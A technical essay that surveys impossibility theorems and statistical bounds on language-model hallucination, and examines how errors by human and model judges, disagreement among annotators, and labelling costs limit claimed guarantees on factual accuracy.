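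The proof starts with a set of models and then constructs a function f, which defines the correct answer to each prompt, so that every model in the set answers some prompt incorrectly. If a program can list the models, a single computable f is enough for all of them. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers every current model, because they all run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length. No program can list all the models that always finish, so the general theorem needs a separate f for each model. No single computable f can make every possible model err, because a program that computes f is itself a possible model and always answers correctly.

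### Which premises hold for real systems

The formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error unless that is also f's answer. Xu and colleagues nevertheless accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their claim to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. For such a model, the argument requires only one of those answers and a world in which it is false. It therefore shows that training examples alone do not logically determine the answer to a new question. This is much weaker than showing that the model's answer will be wrong in the actual world.

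Xu and colleagues extend their result to the real world by arguing that the formal world is part of it. This works only if the real world contains questions whose answers depend on the model in the way the diagonal argument requires. A user can pose such a question by asking a chatbot to name a number one higher than the number it is about to name. Any number it names will be wrong, but it can correctly reply that no such number exists.

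The 2024 paper also lists hard computational problems, which are closer to ordinary use. For example, there are 2ⁿ strings of n letters that use only A and B, or about 1.1 trillion for n = 40, so a model that runs in polynomial time cannot write them all out once n is large enough. No program can decide in every case whether one formula of first-order logic follows from another. These limits don't depend on a truth invented for the proof, but a system that cannot solve a problem can say so, as a person would, instead of stating something false. Bowen Xu, who did not co-write the 2024 paper, makes this reply in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025).

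He also objects to the premise that each question has only one correct answer. If f gives "Canberra", the definition counts "It is Canberra" as a hallucination.

His remaining objection is that infinitely many errors require infinitely many questions, while real prompts have a maximum length. With enough data and storage, a system could memorize the right answer to every possible prompt. This is correct in principle but impractical, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁵³ different prompts of 30 tokens.

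The theorem also covers only models that learn about f from examples of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues state that it does not apply to a model with external knowledge, such as a search engine or a database. This exception is limited, because a model combined with a fixed database is still a single program, so the construction can produce a world in which the database is wrong. The combination avoids this problem only if the outside source gives correct information in whatever world the system is in, as a thermometer does for temperature.

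### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the diagonal argument. They give each question a set of acceptable answers and construct a single ground truth for which every computable model answers infinitely many questions wrongly. This ground truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that made no errors. They then prove that the probability of hallucination can still be made arbitrarily small.

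The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose we number all possible questions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and users ask question i with probability (1/2)ⁱ. Infinitely many questions come after the twentieth, but together they make up only about one in a million of the questions users ask. A model that answered the first twenty correctly and all the others incorrectly would therefore have an error rate of about one in a million.

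The proof uses a learner that memorizes the questions and answers in its training data and returns an empty answer to any other question. Suppose a library's users ask 1,000 different questions, all equally often. After 7,000 random training examples, the chance that a given question has not come up is about e⁻⁷, so the learner fails on about 0.09% of the questions users ask.

This result assumes that the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions, that all the training answers are acceptable, and that there is enough data. To work out how much is enough, the developer must know something about the length of users' questions. The amount needed grows exponentially with that length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁵ strings as long as "What is the capital of Australia", and if the truth follows no pattern and all strings are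 equally likely, the learner has to see most of them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this growth without further assumptions about language. They don't think real models need so much data, because real language has patterns that a learner can use.

Their guarantee bounds the error rate over the whole run of questions, not for each one, so a hostile user can raise it by looking for rare ones. They argue that very improbable errors are negligible in practice, as engineers assume when they compress data, but accept that this depends on the application.

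The memorizing program never hallucinates, whatever users ask, if its empty answers count as abstentions and its training data contain no errors.

### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu accepts that hallucinations can become negligible in a closed world, where future questions resemble the training data. He argues that a generally intelligent system has to work in an open world, where nobody can fix the tasks in advance or assume that the future will match the past.

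He distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorization, a model contradicts a fact in its training data. Developers can in principle correct these errors. In false generalization, the model extends a pattern to a case where the pattern fails. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed on the day the farmer kills it. No finite amount of experience can rule out such mistakes, so he concludes that they are inevitable.

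The argument does not fully support the conclusion, because a system that cannot guarantee its next answer may still get it right, and the argument does not establish a rate at which errors must occur. It also assumes that the system has to guess. Bowen Xu rejects abstention as a solution on the grounds that nobody wants a machine that answers only what it has memorized. He writes that a system that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to answer 1 × 2.

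But those two facts prove the answer, so the system can give it without generalizing from examples. The difficult cases are those where the known facts do not settle the answer, and the system must either abstain or risk being wrong. Bowen Xu agrees that in restricted domains developers can often make hallucinations rare or negligible.

### Writing valid text and recognizing it

Statistical arguments give an error rate. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated language model must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues generalized this result in 2025 by showing that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. If a calibrated model's probabilities don't separate valid texts from errors, the model will write errors.

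In their notation, V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible errors. The training data contain no errors. A test called Is-It-Valid presents either a random text from the training distribution or a uniformly random text from E, with equal probability. The model takes the test by labelling a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. If t is the share of texts that it labels wrongly, and err is the share of errors in what it writes, then

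err ≥ 2t − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately:

- **Errors above the threshold.** Each of these texts comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The model therefore writes such errors at least twice as often as they come up in the test.
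- **Valid texts below the threshold.** Training texts make up half of the test, so twice the rate of these wrong labels equals the share of the training distribution below the threshold. The model's own total below the threshold differs from that share by δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest consists of errors.

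Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

Suppose the texts are statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, who come up equally often in the training distribution. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model with no information about the birthdays gives all 365,000 statements the same probability. That probability is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model labels every statement an error and gets half of the test wrong. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%. If the model instead always gives the correct date for half of the people and gives every date equal probability for the rest, t falls to 25%, and both the bound and the actual error rate fall to about 50%.

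Errors can also arise because a model is too simple. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The trigram model uses only "out of", so it makes the same predictions for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the prompts are equally common and the model has to choose, it is wrong at least half the time.

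This bound has no calibration term, but it no longer applies to a better model. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### When 20% of the facts appear once

Nobody can infer one person's birthday from other people's. A model's error rate on facts like this depends on what proportion of the questions concern facts missing from its training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate that proportion from the data. The share of observations that occur exactly once is close to the probability that the next observation will be something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

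Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, or sr. It counts training examples, not people. If the data mention Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, sr is 2/10, although two of the three people appear only once. With N training examples and w wrong answers to each question, any way of training a model gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

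Suppose a model trains on 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of them are for people mentioned only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. Each birthday question has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model therefore gets at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only one million mentions and the same singleton rate, the third term is almost 12%, and the bound falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate on the larger data set would be at most about 20%, so the 18% bound is close to the best possible.

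The unavoidable errors are about people the training data never mention. A model can memorize a birthday it saw once, and the number of birthdays that appear once matters only because it indicates how many people the model has not seen. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mention them. If users ask mainly about celebrities, the error rate can be much lower.

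### Why the bound applies to calibrated base models

A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to match the distribution of a large collection of text. The penalty for each training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If the texts above the threshold make up 60% of the data but the model gives them a total probability of 50%, raising their probabilities reduces the average penalty. Training therefore tends to bring δ close to zero.

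A calibrated model also gives answers as often as its training text does. People who write about someone's birthday usually know the date, so such text seldom contains "I don't know". The model lacks some of the writers' knowledge, so it has to guess the birthdays of people who don't appear in that text.

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because it abstains much more often than the training text does. In the extreme case, where a system always abstains and the training text abstains only 10% of the time, the miscalibration δ is 0.9 and the lower bound on errors is no longer above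 zero.

Later training can also make a chatbot less well calibrated. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Abstaining prevents the errors but does not supply the missing knowledge. If 20% of birthday questions concern people absent from the training data, a system that never guesses can answer at most 80%. If the developer tolerates errors on 5% of all questions, the system can guess on about 5% more, but only one guess in 365 will be right.

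Looking up the date when a user asks for it is more useful. The proof requires the model's output to be independent of facts missing from the training data, and a successful search removes that independence.

### Generation in the limit

Another line of research asks whether a learner can eventually stop making errors. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a game called language generation in the limit, based on Mark Gold's work from the 1960s. A "language" here is an infinite set of valid strings. The learner knows a collection of possible languages, and an adversary secretly chooses one of them. The adversary reveals that language's strings one at a time and must eventually reveal each one. After each string, the learner must write one that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it writes is valid.

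Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for any countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, call this surprising because Dana Angluin had proved strong impossibility results for the harder task of identifying the adversary's language.

An invented collection of languages shows why writing valid strings is easier than identifying the language. One language contains all the integers, and each of the others contains every integer from some lowest number up. Suppose the adversary has shown 4, −2 and 7. The lowest number could be −2 or −50, or there could be none. The learner can write 8, 9 and 10 without knowing which language is the right one, because every language that contains −2 also contains them.

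#### Validity against breadth

A learner that writes only such safe numbers never writes −3, even if −3 is valid. If it writes −3 when the lowest valid number is −2, it makes an error. Kalavasis and colleagues studied this trade-off between validity and breadth in 2025. Kalai and colleagues summarize the research as showing that, for many collections, a learner that goes beyond its training data must either write invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

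The trade-off is milder if the learner does not have to cover everything. Kleinberg and Wei measured breadth by density, roughly the share of the adversary's language that the learner writes over an endless game. They showed that, for every countable collection, a learner can succeed with a density of at least one half. No learner can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to write strings the adversary has already shown, and those can make up the other half.

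These positive results offer little to a chatbot's users. The definition sets no limit on the number of errors before the last one, and the learner gets no signal when it has made its last error. The learner can also output any valid string, whereas a chatbot has to answer a particular question.

#### Errors that continue at a limited rate

Panigrahi and colleagues allow infinitely many errors but limit the hallucination rate, which is the long-run share of steps on which the learner is wrong. Even a rate of zero permits infinitely many errors, provided they become rare enough. For example, a learner that is wrong at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in the first million steps (0.1%) and a million in the first trillion (0.0001%), and this share keeps falling towards zero.

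This relaxation provably helps with some collections. For at least one collection, a learner can achieve a rate of zero but cannot make only finitely many errors. For every rate β above zero, there is a collection for which a learner can achieve β but nothing lower. In the worst case, the adversary can prevent any given learner from writing even one valid string.

A collection with the worst property can resemble the birthday problem. Suppose each language pairs infinitely many customers with account numbers of any length, and the collection contains every possible pairing. The adversary reveals the customers' numbers in order, choosing for each customer a number the learner has not yet guessed. The learner's earlier guesses about that customer are then all wrong, and the rules forbid it to repeat the revealed pair, so it never writes a valid string.

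Tolerating errors does not always increase breadth either. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection of languages for which a learner can stop making errors only by producing a vanishing share of the target language, and it cannot cover more even if it is allowed any amount of hallucination.

A low hallucination rate can also mislead if the learner repeats itself. If it writes one valid string 99 times and then a false one, its rate is 1%, but half of its distinct strings are false. Panigrahi and colleagues prove similar results for learners that are not allowed to repeat strings.

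All of these negative results require uncountable collections of languages, meaning collections that cannot be put in a numbered list. If every possible language has a finite description, such as a grammar or a program, the collection is countable and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result applies. The negative results therefore concern collections in which some languages have no finite description. Such collections are a reasonable model of arbitrary facts, but not of grammar.

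### Four properties of an internal auction

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) describes a language model as an auction in which its internal components bid to influence the answer. He proves that, under certain conditions, no way of combining the bids can have four properties at once: the bids accurately reflect the components' knowledge, the answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied, every relevant component contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

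In the auction version, the conflict arises when all the components encode the same relevant fact and compete to contribute it. In a second version, it arises when they assign different probabilities to the token that actually comes next. In a third version, which adds up the components' logits, there is always an excess of confidence under the chosen accounting rule. The size of that excess depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, even though the division doesn't change the model's output.

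Such an excess can be justified. Suppose that two components each favour Canberra over Sydney by one logit. Either component alone would give Canberra a probability of 73%. Together they favour it by two logits, which gives 88%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence, also gives 88% if the cities were equally likely at first and the components have independent evidence. But 88% is too high if both components learned from the same unreliable web page.

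The four properties also don't match what most users want. Users care whether an answer is true and perhaps how confident they should be in it, but not which components contributed to it. In Karpowicz's example, someone asks how talks between two countries ended, but the model has only the information that they were negotiating a trade agreement. It can give that information and acknowledge that it doesn't include the outcome, which is the right reply for a user who wants to avoid falsehoods. Karpowicz accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that people may find it less satisfying than an invented result.

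He also states that his theorem does not prove that any output is false. He shows separately that reasoning violates strict conservation of information whenever it makes substantial new content accessible. A correct and useful chain of reasoning can therefore break one of the four properties.

### Ways around each result

A developer can try to avoid these results by letting the system abstain, restricting its domain, or accepting some errors. Whether these approaches work depends on the theorem.

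| Result | What it rules out | Abstention | Restricted domain | Tolerated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | A trained system that always answers and is correct whatever the computable truth | Escapes | Escapes if the developer has a program that computes the right answers | Escapes if use matches the training data and there is enough of it |
| Open-world argument (Bowen Xu) | A guarantee that past patterns will hold in every new case | Escapes, but with fewer answers | Escapes while the domain stays stable | Escapes only while new questions resemble those used to set the rate |
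| Once-seen bound (Kalai and colleagues) | A calibrated base model with an error rate well below the singleton rate, for facts without a pattern | Escapes by giving up calibration | Escapes if the training data cover every fact in the domain | Escapes only if the tolerated rate is at least as high as the bound |
| Validity against breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | For many collections, full coverage of what is valid without continuing errors | The game does not allow it, but writing only safe strings has a similar effect | Escapes for some simpler collections | Does not always help |
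| Limited hallucination rates (Panigrahi and colleagues) | For some uncountable collections, an error rate below a given level | The game does not allow it | Escapes if the collection is countable | Escapes at or above that level, which can be 100% |
| Internal auction (Karpowicz) | All four properties at once, under the stated conditions | Avoids a false answer but may leave available knowledge unused | Escapes the auction version if the components do not compete over the same facts | Does not apply, because the theorem sets no error rate |

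## The judge of truth on which every guarantee rests

The impossibility theorems assume truth is given as a function or a set of valid texts. A real system has only a judge, a person, model or program that decides whether an output meets the specification. For conformal methods, the judge is whoever labelled the calibration examples. For a decoder that masks false statements, it is the database, and for a proof about a company's rules, it is the person who accepted their formal translation. A guarantee about ordinary prose limits how often this judge would reject an output, and the judge can be wrong.

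### Adding the judge's errors to the bound

The judge either rejects a wrong answer or accepts it by mistake. Therefore

P(wrong) ≤ P(the judge rejects) + P(wrong, but the judge accepts).

Suppose a conformal filter ensures that at most 10% of answers contain a claim the judge labels false, and the judge misses a false claim in another 4%. Then at most 14% of answers are wrong. The actual rate may be lower, because judges also label some true claims false. If the judge flags 10% of answers and half of those are in fact right, 9% of all answers are wrong.

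A person has to estimate the 4% by checking a random sample of answers. If 12 out of 300 are wrong although the judge accepted them, the estimate is 4%, but its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 6.4%, which raises the total above 16%. The sample must come from answers that have already been filtered, because if the scoring model and the judge make the same mistakes, the filter tends to keep the false claims that the judge misses.

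*Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives a rare measurement of this problem. Its filter keeps a claim only if answers from several models support it. GPT-4o labelled the claims against Wikipedia, and by its labels 90.6% of the filtered biographies met a 90% target (60% of them were empty). To audit the labels, the researchers compared another model, GPT-5.1, with people on 200 claims. GPT-5.1 caught 19 of the 28 claims that people considered unsupported. If each answer had only one claim, a 10% bound would become 14.7% with a judge that had this detection rate (0.10 × 28/19). With only 28 unsupported claims in the sample, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 51%, which gives a bound between 12% and 20%.

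The audit does not establish GPT-4o's own miss rate, even though GPT-4o made the calibration labels. In a more reassuring separate check, people found that Wikipedia supported 164 of 198 claims that the filter had kept, or 83%. The figure based on GPT-4o's labels was 82% to 87%, depending on the target.

Random labelling mistakes do less harm than lenient ones, which mark false claims as true. In *IntroConformal* (2026), a study of models that describe photographs, flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random cut the error rate from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but raised abstentions from 25% to 77%. When most claims are true, random flips mostly mark true claims as false, so calibration picks a stricter threshold. For example, if 100 of 1,000 claims are false, flipping one label in ten marks 90 true claims as false and only ten false claims as true. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for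 models that choose the better of two answers. With 20% of the labels flipped, many versions of that system accepted almost nothing. A judge that makes only lenient mistakes leads calibration to pick a looser threshold, but neither experiment tested one.

Testers can correct an average for known judge errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, this judge accepts 60%, and if 90% are right, it accepts 84%. A tester who knows both rates can recover the true share of right answers by subtracting 0.3 from the accepted share and dividing the result by 0.6. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that estimates the two rates from a small set of human labels and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. Its experiments concern abusive and unsafe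 text, where the labels are also disputed. Such corrections improve the estimate of an error rate, but they do not identify which wrong answers the judge accepted.

### How often judges and people agree

Recent comparisons cover very different tasks. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audits VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks them against web search results. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses a model to check whether a quotation supports a clinical claim. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares several judges on claims from AI search systems, and *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* covers answers to patients' questions about their eyes.

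| Study | Sample | Judge and people agree | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues | 300 claims | 84%, counting only claims on which both people agreed | 78% |
| Rahali and colleagues | 200 claims | 85% | 100%, on 59 claims from a separate study |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 70 claims with quotations | 89% and 91% | 91% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 102 claims | 80% to 90% across judges, with one annotator | 88%, on 49 of the claims |
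| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | 640 answers, judged for accuracy | 88% and 90% | 84% |

The figures do not show that programs judge better than people. VeriScore's 84% excludes the claims on which the two annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. In the Wikipedia audit, the researchers reviewed 37 disagreements a second time and corrected seven human labels, which raised agreement from 81.5% to 85%.

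Raw agreement can also be high by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the Wikipedia audit, people accepted 86% of the claims and GPT-5.1 accepted 80%, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. They actually agreed on 85%, which gives a kappa of only 0.47. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), two annotators endorsed more than 99% of a judge's verdicts and a third endorsed 92%, but the third agreed with the others hardly more than chance would predict. The researchers treat the exercise as a limited check because almost all the labels were the same.

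Experts can disagree even with the source in front of them. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, specialists checked 631 facts in summaries of cancer research, and the kappa for their agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43. A 95% target is hard to interpret when two careful people label a fifth of the claims differently, because the same system may meet the target with one person's labels and miss it with the other's.

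How often the judge disagrees with human annotators matters less for a guarantee than whether it accepts false claims or rejects true ones. Where both annotators agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were true, but only 65% of those it rejected were false. In the study of clinical quotations, both annotators confirmed all 30 claims that the judge had labelled fully supported, though a sample that small is still consistent with an error rate of about 10%.

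That judge only had to compare a claim with a short passage, and judges do best on such narrow questions. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a model and a physician agreed on 96.5% of 200 cases when they only had to decide whether two diagnoses matched. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, set a harder task with claims from chatbot answers about rumours on Japanese social media. Six models read part of a web page containing the evidence and decided whether it supported a claim, refuted it or left it open. They were right 65% to 75% of the time. All six did worse on claims that directly answered the user's question than on background details. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 67% on the direct answers and 77% on the background.

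The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of judge. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. A guarantee calibrated with one source therefore provides little information about errors measured against another.

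### Claims that are hard to judge

Methods that check an answer claim by claim assume that each claim is true or false by itself. In the Japanese study, people could not determine from the approved sources whether 29% of 1,913 claims were true or false, and another 9% were opinions or other statements that have no truth value. Better references or a clearer specification can make some difficult claims checkable, but not all.

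A chatbot's correct answer about who runs a company becomes false when that person resigns. Niwa and colleagues attach a date to every label, because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time. The specification has to fix the date, and the reference has to be recent enough for that date. A developer also has to recheck old calibration labels, since an answer marked as true may have become false.

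A better reference cannot settle whether the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War, because historians can read the same documents and still disagree about how much weight the treaty deserves. A clearer specification can require the chatbot to attribute such judgements, as in "Keynes argued in 1919 that the treaty would damage Europe's economy", and anyone can check the attribution. Somebody still has to decide which historians and economists to include, and the selection can be one-sided even if every attribution is accurate.

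Nobody can check today whether "house prices will fall next year" is true. A specification could require the model to make a different claim instead. It could require a probability, and testers could later check whether such probabilities were calibrated. Or it could permit only attributed forecasts, such as a central bank's published estimate.

Omissions are harder to deal with. "You can take ibuprofen" may be acceptable general advice, but it can endanger someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin if the answer leaves out the warning. A judge who checks claims one at a time has nothing to mark as false. A filter can even cause the omission by deleting a warning that has a low score. In a narrow field, a clearer specification can list the facts an answer must include. No such list exists for open questions, and a more detailed reference does not determine which details matter to a particular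 user. People also find completeness harder to judge than accuracy. In the study of eye questions, the kappa between the two clinicians was 0.66 for accuracy and 0.57 for completeness, while the model's kappa with them was above 0.74 for accuracy and below 0.48 for completeness.

Other claims are true separately but false when combined. "Michael Jordan won six NBA championships" and "Michael Jordan taught machine learning at Berkeley" are both true, but of different men. If a chatbot joins them with "he also", the result describes a person who doesn't exist. Better references can help by giving each person a unique identifier. A clearer specification can also require the system to work out whom each name and pronoun refers to before anyone judges the claims. Niwa and colleagues used a model for this step, so its mistakes became another possible source of error.

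Showing the judge the whole answer does not always improve its judgments. When one of the models tested, LLM-jp-4, was given the question and full answer as well as the claim and the decisive passage, the share of claims it labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%. It seems to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence.

### What theory proves about automatic detection

A program that learned to recognize hallucinations could replace the human judge. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study this idea with a variant of generation in the limit, the game in which an adversary reveals valid strings one at a time. In the variant, the adversary also picks a set G of everything that some language model writes. At each step, the detector sees another true statement and may ask whether particular statements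 belong to G or to any of the candidate languages. It then guesses whether G contains a falsehood, and it succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on.

A detector can provably succeed for a countable collection of languages exactly when a learner can identify which language the adversary chose. A learner that has identified the language can check the model's statements against that language one by one. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify the language by treating each candidate language as if it were a model's output. The learner uses true examples to eliminate candidates that leave out something true, and the detector to eliminate those that contain something false. Eventually, the first remaining candidate is the right one.

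Angluin's earlier results show that identification fails for many collections, including the integer languages from the previous section, which may or may not have a lowest number. Suppose that a model writes every integer. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because 0 may be the lowest valid number. The adversary then reveals −1, continues upward until the detector reports a hallucination again, and reveals −2. If this goes on forever, the adversary reveals every integer. Every integer is then valid, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector reported a hallucination infinitely often.

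(The paper's own example, with languages made of the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on, does not work. Its text claims that no detector exists for this collection, but the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the language. The mistake does not affect the theorem.)

Labelled errors make detection possible. If the adversary lists every possible statement with a correct label, true or false, the detector only has to check whether the model writes any statement labelled false. Any falsehood the model writes eventually appears in the list. This works for every countable collection, but there is no limit on how long it takes, and the theorem assumes a judge who never mislabels a statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

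Both results concern whether a model ever writes a falsehood. They do not cover detectors that compare a single claim with a document, or that only have to keep their error rate below some limit. The negative result does not apply to detectors that have been given labelled errors, as many practical ones have.

#### A supervisor who sees only text

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, ask what a supervisor can verify from the answer alone. They call a system honest if it almost always gives the correct answer when a question has one and almost always abstains when it does not. In their example, a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study exists in one possible world but not in another. A model that sees only the question behaves identically in both. To be honest in both, it would have to give the correct answer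 and abstain, each with a probability above one half, which is impossible.

Retrieval can supply the missing information, so the paper proves another theorem about training. It assumes that checking a plausible invention would exceed the supervisor's budget in either world. The supervisor then sees the same text and gives the same reward in both, so the model cannot learn to give that answer only where it is true. But a supervisor could reward abstention whenever checking would exceed the budget. The model would then withhold some correct answers, which violates the definition of honesty, but it would not invent a study.

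Adding judges does not help if each one sees only the previous judge's report. The theorem does not apply if a later judge rereads the answer with a larger budget, looks up a source or receives the model's token probabilities. Mason and Anand also exclude carefully prepared training data, whose facts people may have had enough time to check.

They tested the alternatives on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 questions, half of which had no answer. The models tended to be more confident in made-up answers than in correct ones. Their stated confidence had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A supervisor could reverse this ranking and reach 0.64 to 0.72, so the text was still informative. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, reached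 0.76.

Without checks, the systems behaved correctly 76% of the time. When the supervisor could check 30% of the answers, choosing them by entropy raised this to 90.2%, compared with 87.6% for choosing them by length. Entropy failed on citations because the models generated invented references with lower entropy than real ones. Looking up the references worked better.

### The cost of judging, relabelling and long chains

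Niwa and colleagues had three people judge each claim, at a total cost of about $7.50 per claim. Their chatbot answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so a fully labelled answer cost about $85. At that price, labelling the minimum of 99 calibration examples for a 99% target would cost about $8,400, and the minimum of 999 for a 99.9% target would cost about $85,000.

A model judge is much faster than a human one. *Artificial Authority* reports that a model took 22 seconds to assess a clinical summary, while physicians took about ten minutes. At those rates, 999 summaries would take the model about six hours and physicians about 167. The developer still needs some human labels to estimate how often the model judge is wrong.

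A model update can make most of this work obsolete. The theorem that Rahali and colleagues use requires the developer to fix the whole pipeline before calibration, including the model that splits answers into claims and the rule for what happens when no claim survives. Changing any of these parts requires recalibration. A new version of the chatbot also produces claims that the old labels do not cover. With four updates a year, human labels for a 99.9% target would cost about $340,000 annually. Short answers are cheaper to relabel because a program can often compare them with a stored reference answer.

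Costs rise again when a system works in several steps, as an agent does when it searches for flights, compares prices and writes an itinerary. The simplest way to combine guarantees is to add the error bounds:

P(at least one step fails) ≤ P(step 1 fails) + … + P(step k fails).

If each of ten steps has at most a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, however the failures are related. If each step fails exactly 1% of the time, that chance is 9.6% when the failures are independent and 1% when all ten steps always fail together. To guarantee at most 1% overall, the developer can hold each step to 0.1%, which takes at least 999 calibration examples per step, or 9,990 judged results in total. With 100 steps at 1% each, the combined bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If an agent chooses its own number of steps, the developer needs a fixed maximum to calculate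 any bound.

Each step's bound must also hold for the inputs the step receives in use. If a developer calibrates the price comparison on airline pages but the agent feeds it summaries written by another model, the 1% bound may no longer hold. The judge's mistakes also add up across steps, so if it misses a failure in another 0.4% of cases at each step, the bound for ten steps rises from 10% to 14%.

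Ten correct steps can still produce a bad result. One step may correctly find a flight that lands on 3 May and another a hotel room that is free from 4 May, which leaves the traveller without a bed for a night. A developer can cover such failures by judging the finished itinerary instead of the separate steps. A 99% target then needs at least 99 complete runs, however many steps each contains, but a person has to check every full itinerary, and changing any step means repeating all the runs and checks.
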